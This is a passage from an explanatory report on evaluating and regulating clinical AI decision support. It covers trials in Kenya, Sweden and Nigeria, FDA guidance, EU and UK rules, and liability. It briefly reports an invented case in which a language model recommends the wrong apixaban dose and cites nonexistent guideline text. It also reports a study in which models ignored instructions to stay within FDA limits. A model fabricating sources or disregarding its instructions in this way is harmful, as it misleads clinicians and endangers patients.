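| Clinic with mostly mild cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with more serious cases | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

AI cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the AI group has a higher failure rate overall because most of its patients attended the clinic with more serious cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's adjusted result accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is a better guide than the raw percentages. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.

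The adjusted result is still compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was a lot to expect. AI Consult probably helped a little, but the trial did not prove it.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic have illnesses that would clear up anyway, so even much better decisions change few outcomes. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. By the time such a trial ended, the clinics would probably have moved to a newer model.

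### Why breast screening was easier to evaluate

A Swedish trial of breast screening did reach that size, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, with 44% less reading work in the AI group.

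Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about one in 4,800 women. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval for this difference that includes zero. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly succeeded, because the data are consistent with a rate up to 18% higher.

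Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. About two-thirds of the gain came from finding more cancers and one-third from the lower rate of interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is a sign of real benefit according to the position paper.

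This trial was larger than the one in Kenya, and mistakes were easier to detect. Radiologists answer one question about each woman, and further tests can usually show whether they were right. If they miss a cancer that matters, it will usually grow until somebody diagnoses it. AI Consult covered everything from fevers to high blood pressure, and if an officer missed something, the patient might recover anyway or go elsewhere, so the mistake might never be discovered.

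Even with those advantages, nearly five years passed between the first women joining in April 2021 and the results on interval cancers appearing in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier safety check, in which the researchers analysed data from the first 80,033 women to check that cancer detection had not fallen. Developers who release a new version every few months could do the same, checking early for obvious harm and waiting longer for proof of benefit.

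### Better notes or better care?

Both Kenyan studies judged the quality of decisions mostly from written notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the decisions. A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, tested this.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined patients and drafted a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, so no patient's treatment depended on the model. Afterwards, the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which one the model had influenced.

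The health workers said the feedback improved care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in about the same share of the revised ones. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often, but they included tests of little use more often.

The results for laboratory tests were similar. The feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that one case, the model had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the drug.

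Among 59 patients, senior doctors who only read the notes found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients found a drop of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. The senior doctors were more highly trained and may have recognised benefits that the clinic physicians missed, especially in treating high blood pressure. But the clinic physicians knew things about the patients that were not in the notes. A hospital that evaluates a tool by auditing records should therefore have someone re-examine at least a sample of the patients.

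The Nigerian result weakens the case for treating better notes as proof of better care. It doesn't refute the Kenyan result, because the health workers in Nigeria had less training than clinical officers, many of the patients were beyond their usual scope, and the tool was a prototype from early 2025.

### What acceptance rates measure

Companies that sell coding assistants often report the share of suggestions that programmers accept. This is a reasonable measure for code, because programmers usually discover a bad line when the program fails. It is less reasonable for clinical AI, since a doctor may never learn that a suggested dose was wrong.

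In clinical care, a high acceptance rate can be a warning sign, even though a vendor would prefer to quote it. Of the two imaginary wards compared earlier, Ward A accepted 98% of suggestions and Ward B accepted 86%, but Ward B caught seven times as many of the wrong ones.

The Nigerian study shows how little the rate can reveal. Health workers followed 34% of the model's recommendations. With the clinic physician's own plan as the standard, they followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to it and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. Their choices were therefore barely better than chance. (Another language model, GPT-5, sorted the recommendations, so these figures are approximate.)

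The acceptance rate also depends on whether partial acceptance counts. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, so the rate was 20% counting only full acceptance and 77% counting both. Officers fully followed at most about a fifth of the advice rated safe and appropriate. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases, so under-reliance was a much bigger problem with these alerts than excessive trust.

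An acceptance rate doesn't count advice the tool should have given but didn't. In the study by Korom and colleagues, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was green, meaning it raised no concern for the clinician to accept or reject.

Rewarding clinicians for accepting AI suggestions also creates problems. Penda told clinicians how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues', which probably helped because they had been ignoring a lot of good advice. But clinicians may respond by rewording a note to clear an alert, or by following an alert that is wrong. One complained that AI Consult flagged injections in red even when the clinician had noted that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

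The acceptance rate has some use as an alarm. If doctors have accepted about 70% of a tool's suggestions for months and the rate drops to 50% in a week, something has changed and somebody should look into it. But the overall rate can't replace separate acceptance rates for good and bad advice.

### Clinicians who learn, and predictions that change the result

Clinicians with AI Consult gradually made fewer mistakes before receiving its feedback. The share of their visits in which its first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the shadow group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. This is good for patients but complicates testing. If a hospital randomised patients instead of clinicians, the same doctor would treat some patients with the tool and others without it. What the doctor learned from the tool would also help the patients treated without it, so the tool would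 look less useful than it was. If the doctor came to depend on the tool, those patients would get worse care and the tool would look more useful than it was.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, only 51 of which dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated exposure. They propose a trial in which some clinicians always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it on different dates. The performance of those who lose it would show whether using it had improved or weakened their own skills.

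Acting on a correct prediction can also distort the data used to evaluate it, because each case that staff prevent looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose the earlier sepsis alarm gave its warning before the illness developed, and prompt treatment then prevented 9 of the 18 cases it had correctly predicted. The records would show 11 cases of sepsis, 9 of them with an alarm. Measured sensitivity would fall from 90% to 82%, and the share of alarms followed by sepsis would fall from 16% to 8%. If developers retrained the software on those records, the nine patients would be counted as people who had never been in danger.

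A silent trial avoids this, because nobody acts on the alarm. After launch, a hospital can compare similar wards with and without the alarm, and count all cases of sepsis instead of only those that followed an alarm.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Rolling back an AI system is hard even for engineers. Alenezi points out that a model may depend on particular data definitions or search indexes, so the team has to restore those along with the model. Access controls can fail too. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error temporarily gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult.

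Restoring the previous version of faulty warfarin-dosing software protects future patients, but those who were prescribed a wrong dose last week are still taking it. The hospital therefore also has to find them, correct their doses and repeat their blood tests. It can do this quickly only if it has recorded which version produced each suggestion and what the doctor did with it, and even then it will be too late to prevent harm to patients who have already bled.

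Withdrawing a tool can also cause harm, because clinicians who have come to rely on it may miss things they would once have caught. A hospital that switches off a faulty tool should tell its staff what the tool had been checking and who will check it now.

### Updates and drift

An update can improve a tool on average and still make it worse for particular patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammogram reader on 117,709 past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But it gave a lower score to 11 of those cancers that the older version had scored highest, including three that both radiologists had rated as at least intermediate suspicion. Among the 200 interval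 cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it.

Of all 937 cancers, 81 gained the highest score and 35 lost it. A strict regression test would block this update, since the new version fails on cases that the old one got right. Blocking it would be wrong here, but the hospital should look for a pattern among the 35. It should also recheck its workload, because the new version gives about 5% more mammograms the highest score.

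A tool can become less accurate without being updated, because the patients, the diseases or the records change. This is called drift. In the Nigerian study, the model's feedback reduced malaria testing during the dry season, when malaria was rare, but the same advice could be dangerous in the rainy season.

Retraining a model on recent data can make it worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that corrupted data can look just like drift, and a model retrained on it learns the corruption. If a clinic's new scales recorded children's weights in pounds instead of kilograms, the remedy would be to fix the scales. The paper also distinguishes checks that need outcomes from checks that need only the incoming data. The clinic may wait weeks to learn that doses have become less accurate, but it could notice within a day that the recorded weights of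 its five-year-olds had jumped to 40 kilograms.

One proposed procedure chooses between retraining, alerting a person and rolling back, and it tries each retrained model on a small share of cases first. In tests on 13 streams of data, it did not consistently beat simpler methods. When retraining required very few resources, skipping the small-scale trial improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. However, the tests weighted all errors equally. A hospital has more reason to be cautious, because one serious injury can outweigh many small gains in accuracy.

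### What incident reports miss

Reports from staff and patients are often the last chance to discover a fault. Any staff member at Penda can report a safety concern, and its quality team reviews every report. During the ten weeks of the 2025 study, Penda received 12 reports, seven of them from the AI group. Three of those seven involved alerts that might have prevented or reduced harm if clinicians had seen or followed them. In another three, AI Consult did not suggest a safer option. One of these involved a patient in early pregnancy who received a drug she should not have had. In the seventh, the record contained too little information for the tool to help.

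The reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because so few problems were reported. Nearly 40,000 visits produced 12 reports, yet physicians who read a sample of the notes found treatment errors in about half of them. Most of those errors probably did no lasting damage, but some must have gone unreported. Comparing the two groups' totals of seven and five reports is also useless, because numbers that small vary by chance and staff may report more readily when a tool is new.

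Reports are better for finding kinds of failure than for counting them. They start from a patient who came to harm, so they can reveal omissions that a review of the tool's alerts would miss. The pregnancy case would not have appeared among the 1,000 red alerts, because the tool raised no alert about the drug. Each case can become a new regression test, but only a random audit can show how often the same failure affects other patients.

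## What do regulators check, and what do they leave to the clinician?

Penda Health chose to hide its tool's alerts from half of its clinicians, audit their notes and review every safety report. Whether a developer or hospital must do any of this depends on the country, and on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. In the United States, the maker of a device usually has to give the FDA evidence before selling it and report serious injuries afterwards. The maker of software that is not a device has neither duty, so the clinician's own check may be the only one.

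### Four conditions for avoiding FDA review

Congress drew the American line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some decision support out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA explains how it reads that law in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it last revised on January 29, 2026. The FDA lists that version as final, and Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) still treated it as current in November. Guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that departs from it risks a dispute with the agency. Software stays outside device regulation only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these conditions:

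1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

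Software that reads medical images counts as a device, even if a radiologist could easily check its output against the image. Drug-interaction alerts normally don't. The sepsis alarm in the earlier example would be a device because it gives a specific and urgent warning. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device, because repeated measurements form a pattern.

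### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The condition about independent review matters most here because it replaces the regulator's check with the clinician's. The FDA wants developers to explain in plain language how they developed and tested the software, with enough detail for doctors to judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data. The software should also show how the facts in each patient's record led to the recommendation. The most important information should come first so that doctors aren't overwhelmed.

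Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects a program to give the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression drugs, both using a database of clinical studies. The cancer program doesn't count as a device because it provides the full study reports, points out the studies that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does count as a device because it leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the matching studies.

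*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Shiyi Xu, 2026) describes an invented case in which this kind of information would have helped. An 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg needs apixaban, a drug that prevents clots. The label calls for a lower dose if the patient meets at least two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, which suggests weak kidneys. This patient's creatinine is 1.7, so all three apply. A language model recommends the full dose anyway and cites guideline text that does not exist. The doctor, in a hurry, approves it, and the patient has a severe bleed.

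If the software had displayed the label's criteria next to the patient's age, weight and creatinine, the doctor could have spotted the mistake in seconds. Disclosure helps much less when the software omits a recommendation it should have made, because the doctor then has no basis to review.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the independent-review condition, in the FDA's view, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything.

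A program that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third condition, because the FDA considers this more than a recommendation. In its 2022 guidance, the agency applied this even when only one option made sense, so programs had to list alternatives alongside the right answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that developers found it hard to satisfy the FDA and follow good clinical practice at the same time.

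The FDA still reads the law the same way, but it now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain products. Software that gives a single answer qualifies if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets every other condition. Software for urgent decisions fails one of those conditions, so it doesn't qualify. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can withdraw this leniency later more easily than if it had declared such software exempt.

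The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of programs that differ in one important respect:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates the software |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Sends a patient with chronic low back pain to one form of care, such as a spine surgeon | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
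| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The heart programs may use identical inputs and be equally accurate, but they differ in how much time the doctor has to respond. A doctor can read about the software and then discuss a long-term risk at the next appointment, but a warning about the next 24 hours calls for immediate action. Likewise, someone with chronic back pain can usually wait while the doctor considers a referral, whereas someone who has just fallen off a ladder may have an unstable spine.

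The FDA doesn't say at what point, between a day and several years ahead, a prediction stops being urgent. It counts software as urgent if it uses daily measurements to predict hospital admission for heart failure, but it gives no time limit. A developer whose program predicts heart attacks within two weeks would have to guess whether it counts as urgent or ask the FDA.

The condition about a single appropriate option is also hard to apply. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In the apixaban case only the lower dose was appropriate, so a program that recommended it alone would fit the policy. But the model's recommendation of the full dose was just as definite. The software often has to work out whether a patient has only one appropriate option, and its developer can't know the answer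 for every future patient.

Software that recommends a single warfarin dose probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, since several slightly different doses may be reasonable. The developer would have a better claim if the software offered two or three doses, but that would not make the doctor any more likely to ask about antibiotics.

### A language model at the boundary

A general language model is harder to classify than any of these programs. If a physician types a description of a patient with chronic back pain and asks what to do next, the text meets the condition about inputs, but an uploaded scan would not. The FDA also expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines. That is much easier to show for a tool that searches guidelines and displays the relevant passages than for a model that relies on what it learned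 in training.

A list of options for the physician would meet the exemption's third condition. But the same model may give the same list to a patient, and software that advises patients does not qualify. The physician's next question may also be about a patient who has suddenly lost feeling in both legs, and the urgency of that decision can put the software outside the exemption. A language model can therefore qualify for one question and not for the next, whereas conventional software performs the function its developer gave it.

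A language model may give advice that would make it count as a medical device, even when told to stay within the FDA's rules. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two popular models with this instruction, and both readily gave such advice. Those models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

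Xu argues that language models fail the independent-review condition altogether. Clinicians can't inspect the calculations that produce an answer, and a model's explanation of its reasoning is just more generated text. A model may also cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and its answers usually don't show how uncertain they are.

The strength of this argument depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process that produced the answer, no language model can pass, and neither could many older statistical models. The FDA seems to ask for less, since it accepts a summary of the general approach and lists AI techniques among the approaches a developer might summarise. If "basis" means the evidence for the recommendation, a model that quotes the apixaban label accurately could pass. Xu's point about citations holds on either reading, because doctors in the CORA study seldom resisted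 a wrong answer when a source appeared to support it.

A general chatbot may never have to meet these conditions. Software counts as a device when it is intended for medical use, and a company that sells a chatbot for everything from recipes to tax returns can deny that intent. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. A specialised medical tool makes medical claims, so it has to meet the four conditions or go through review. This gives general chatbots a regulatory advantage, even though specialised clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error on the NOHARM cases.

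In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper leaves open which generative AI products count as medical devices.

### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of the exemption argue that doctors are trained to weigh advice from textbooks, colleagues and drug companies, and can do the same with software if they know what its advice is based on. When the FDA relaxed its guidance in January, then-commissioner Marty Makary said the change would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to the later discussion paper, warns that badly designed rules could delay useful tools,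 discourage investment and help foreign competitors.

Regulatory delay can harm patients. When primary care physicians used AI in the test by Bergamaschi and colleagues, the share of their plans that followed guidelines rose by almost 20 percentage points. If a tool helps that much in practice, patients miss that benefit during every month of review. Still, the FDA's target for its most common type of review is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Collecting the evidence may take much longer, but a hospital should want most of that evidence anyway.

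Critics reply that the exemption relies on a human check that often fails. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative tools to reach clinics without the FDA permission they would probably have needed under the old policy. They want research on how a tool should hand over to a doctor, such as how many diagnoses it should list, because an explanation alone doesn't make the handover safe. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who think the FDA was at times too strict with low-risk software, also ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety. They find it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

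The two sides also disagree about automation bias. The FDA is concerned that urgency worsens it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this concern controversial, because physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and notes that the agency's only citation is an aeronautics paper from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the concern, since several experiments with clinicians have now found the same bias.

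The Pakistani trial gives another reason to doubt the FDA's line, because its physicians had both time and training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Enough time doesn't guarantee that a check works, even if too little time may make it fail. The FDA's guidance treats being able to review a recommendation as nearly the same as reviewing it. It says developers may "in some cases" need to test whether their design works for users, but the FDA doesn't ask them to measure how often users catch wrong recommendations.

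Disclosure is probably enough for an interaction alert based on a simple rule, but it protects much less when the software gives long, fluent advice on subjects the doctor doesn't know well. The FDA can't simply remove the exemption for such software, because Congress wrote it into law. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring a particular software function back under regulation, but only after notice and public comment. The Secretary must also find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, which is difficult when nobody is required to count the injuries.

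### What the makers of devices have to show

Most AI devices in the United States go through 510(k) review, in which the maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, which creates a category that later products can use for comparison. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker usually has to supply clinical trial results.

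For software that reads medical images, the core evidence is typically a test on stored scans. The developer compares the software's results with specialists' readings and reports its sensitivity and specificity. Some developers also compare how well doctors read the scans with and without the software. This validation can be rigorous, but it doesn't measure how many wrong suggestions a hospital's own busy doctors would catch. Showing that a product is equivalent to an older one also doesn't prove that either improves patients' health.

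Generative AI fits this system poorly, because nobody can test every question a doctor might type. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a spokesperson for its parent department said after the August paper that none of them used generative AI. That seems to conflict with news from June. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company UpDoc had announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. Both statements could be true if UpDoc's language model only handles the conversation and the cleared medical function works without it, but neither confirms this.

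In a discussion paper, the FDA considers evaluating generative AI devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. A device would first take benchmark tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication. Its maker would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, using methods that range from old patient records or a silent trial to a randomised trial. The method would depend on the device's risk, which is based on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

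The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a doctor who passes an examination has usually also learned many things it did not cover, whereas a model can score well on a benchmark and fail at something any junior doctor would manage. Goodman and Morgan give the example of AI doing very well in medical examinations but badly at recognising when to ask for help. The confirmation stage therefore deserves more weight than the benchmark.

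None of this is policy yet. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, but Covington warns that formal policy on generative AI could be several steps away. Meanwhile, companies have a reason to avoid FDA regulation, and the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

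### Plans for updates and duties after release

A developer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for software that improves every few months, so the FDA lets developers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without another review. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them.

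A plan for a mammogram reader might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity and specificity on a sealed set of cases do not fall. A change outside the plan, such as using the software on ultrasound images, would need a new review. The plan's safety depends on its tests. The Norwegian mammogram update would have passed a test of overall sensitivity even though it scored some cancers lower, so a good plan should also require the developer to check which patients do worse.

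Language models make such plans harder to keep, because the device's maker may rent the underlying model from a supplier that changes it. The FDA intends to judge the finished device and hold its maker responsible. In the discussion paper, it asks whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect a supplier's changes. It also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications.

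Once a device is on the market, its manufacturer must report to the FDA any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Doctors' offices have no such duty, and a hospital's duty begins only when someone suspects that the device played a part.

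Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring are looser than they should be, and that it is often unclear who must ensure a tool keeps working. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if tools were monitored more closely afterwards. It is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, in which selected companies collect data from real use without first getting permission to market their products.

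That trade could speed up useful tools, but it would be safe only if monitoring found problems quickly and somebody acted on them. A clinic may need months to detect a doubling of serious outcomes, as the earlier canary-release calculation showed. The FDA has also left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses.

### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients. Software that informs such decisions is at least class IIa, the lower of two middle risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to serious deterioration or surgery, and class III if a wrong decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration.

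Both American heart programs and both back pain programs would therefore be devices in Europe. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to inspect devices. The maker must evaluate clinical evidence, manage risks, and follow the device's performance after release. It generally has to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died. The notified body must also approve significant changes before the maker releases them.

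Many language models escape these requirements in practice. A general chatbot without a medical purpose is not a device in Europe either. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* concludes that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice are available in the EU, likely illegally. Properly certifying a language model is also hard. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the model's general abilities conflict with the regulation's requirement that the maker define a medical purpose and then estimate and control the risks. For example, a model adapted to write discharge letters can still answer questions about chemotherapy.

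The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 14 requires the maker to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. The article also specifically requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

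As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's human oversight duty does not yet apply to AI medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and set August 2, 2027 as the date the duty would begin to apply to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028. A month later it also proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Until the duty applies, European hospitals depend mainly on the Medical Device Regulation.

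The duty would improve on the FDA's approach in one respect, since it covers the overseer's training and authority as well as the information on the screen. But overseers who are aware of automation bias can still fail to resist it, and neither the maker nor the hospital would have to measure how many wrong suggestions overseers catch.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU rules. Under these rules, much decision support falls into class I, the lowest class, where the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the requirements. The MHRA has said it plans to move more software into higher classes, where an independent body would check it. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

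The agency's position on language models depends on the maker's purpose and claims, much as it does elsewhere. According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model developed, adapted or advertised for a medical purpose probably is a medical device.

Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to run a more detailed system for collecting and assessing safety data after their products are sold, and to report serious incidents within 15 days at most. For class I software, this means a regulator may first look closely at a product after something has gone wrong.

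### What hospitals have to check

England places a clearer duty on hospitals than the United States does. The NHS standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that installs health software to keep a hazard log, produce a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. The standard covers health software in general, so a hospital must comply even if the software isn't a medical device. Under this duty, somebody should ask what happens when an outside clinic's note never reaches the warfarin program. But a hospital could meet the duty to manage hazards without measuring the tool's accuracy on its own patients.

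EU hospitals that build devices for their own use can skip assessment by a notified body only if they justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, document the design, and review experience from clinical use.

American hospitals have no general federal duty to validate an AI tool before using it. Their laboratories, however, must verify a new FDA-cleared blood test before reporting its results. The laboratory has to check that the test is as accurate and precise there as the manufacturer claims, and that the normal ranges suit its patients. A hospital doesn't have to run comparable checks on an AI sepsis alarm, though the alarm's performance at that hospital is at least as likely to differ from the manufacturer's claims.

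A 2024 federal rule against discrimination required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to find decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that recommends local testing and continued monitoring. The guidance was voluntary when it was issued, so a hospital could ignore it and keep its accreditation.

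Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not like commercial devices. These centres have the staff to test a model thoroughly, and they see the patients it affects.

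Most hospitals are not academic centres, and if they had to validate every tool locally, they might not be able to do it well. If a small hospital tested the sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients and it detected 18 of 20 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. To measure it to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 140 cases, or 7,000 patients at the same rate of sepsis. Several small hospitals could pool their results, though this would measure the alarm's average performance across all of them. Each hospital can still check on its own, in days rather than years, whether the alarm receives the right data and how often it goes off.

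## Who is liable when a suggestion harms a patient?

If the developer, the hospital and the doctor all miss a wrong suggestion and it injures a patient, she can sue the doctor who followed it, the hospital that treated her or the company that made the software for compensation. She can't sue the software itself, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Each claim requires different proof.

### Three routes to compensation

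The usual claim against a doctor is negligence. The patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, which is rarely in dispute, that the care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent clinician, and that this caused her injury. In England, under the 1957 Bolam test, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision. The later Bolitho case added that this opinion has to withstand logical analysis. American malpractice law varies between states, but it also relies heavily on expert evidence about what competent doctors do.

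A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a tool without testing it or by failing to train staff. English hospitals also have a non-delegable duty, which means they stay responsible for a patient's treatment even when someone else supplies part of it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, applied that duty to AI in its July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. In one example, an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, uses a company's diagnostic tool. The trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken on (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). According to A&O Shearman's *AI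 liability*, the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The statement isn't binding, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

Under product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. A developer can also be liable in negligence. The taskforce suggests that a developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. Companies that make general-purpose models are further removed from the patient. They will not usually be liable for harms they couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

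| Claim | What the patient must prove | What AI makes harder to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the doctor | Substandard care caused the injury | That a competent doctor would have noticed the error |
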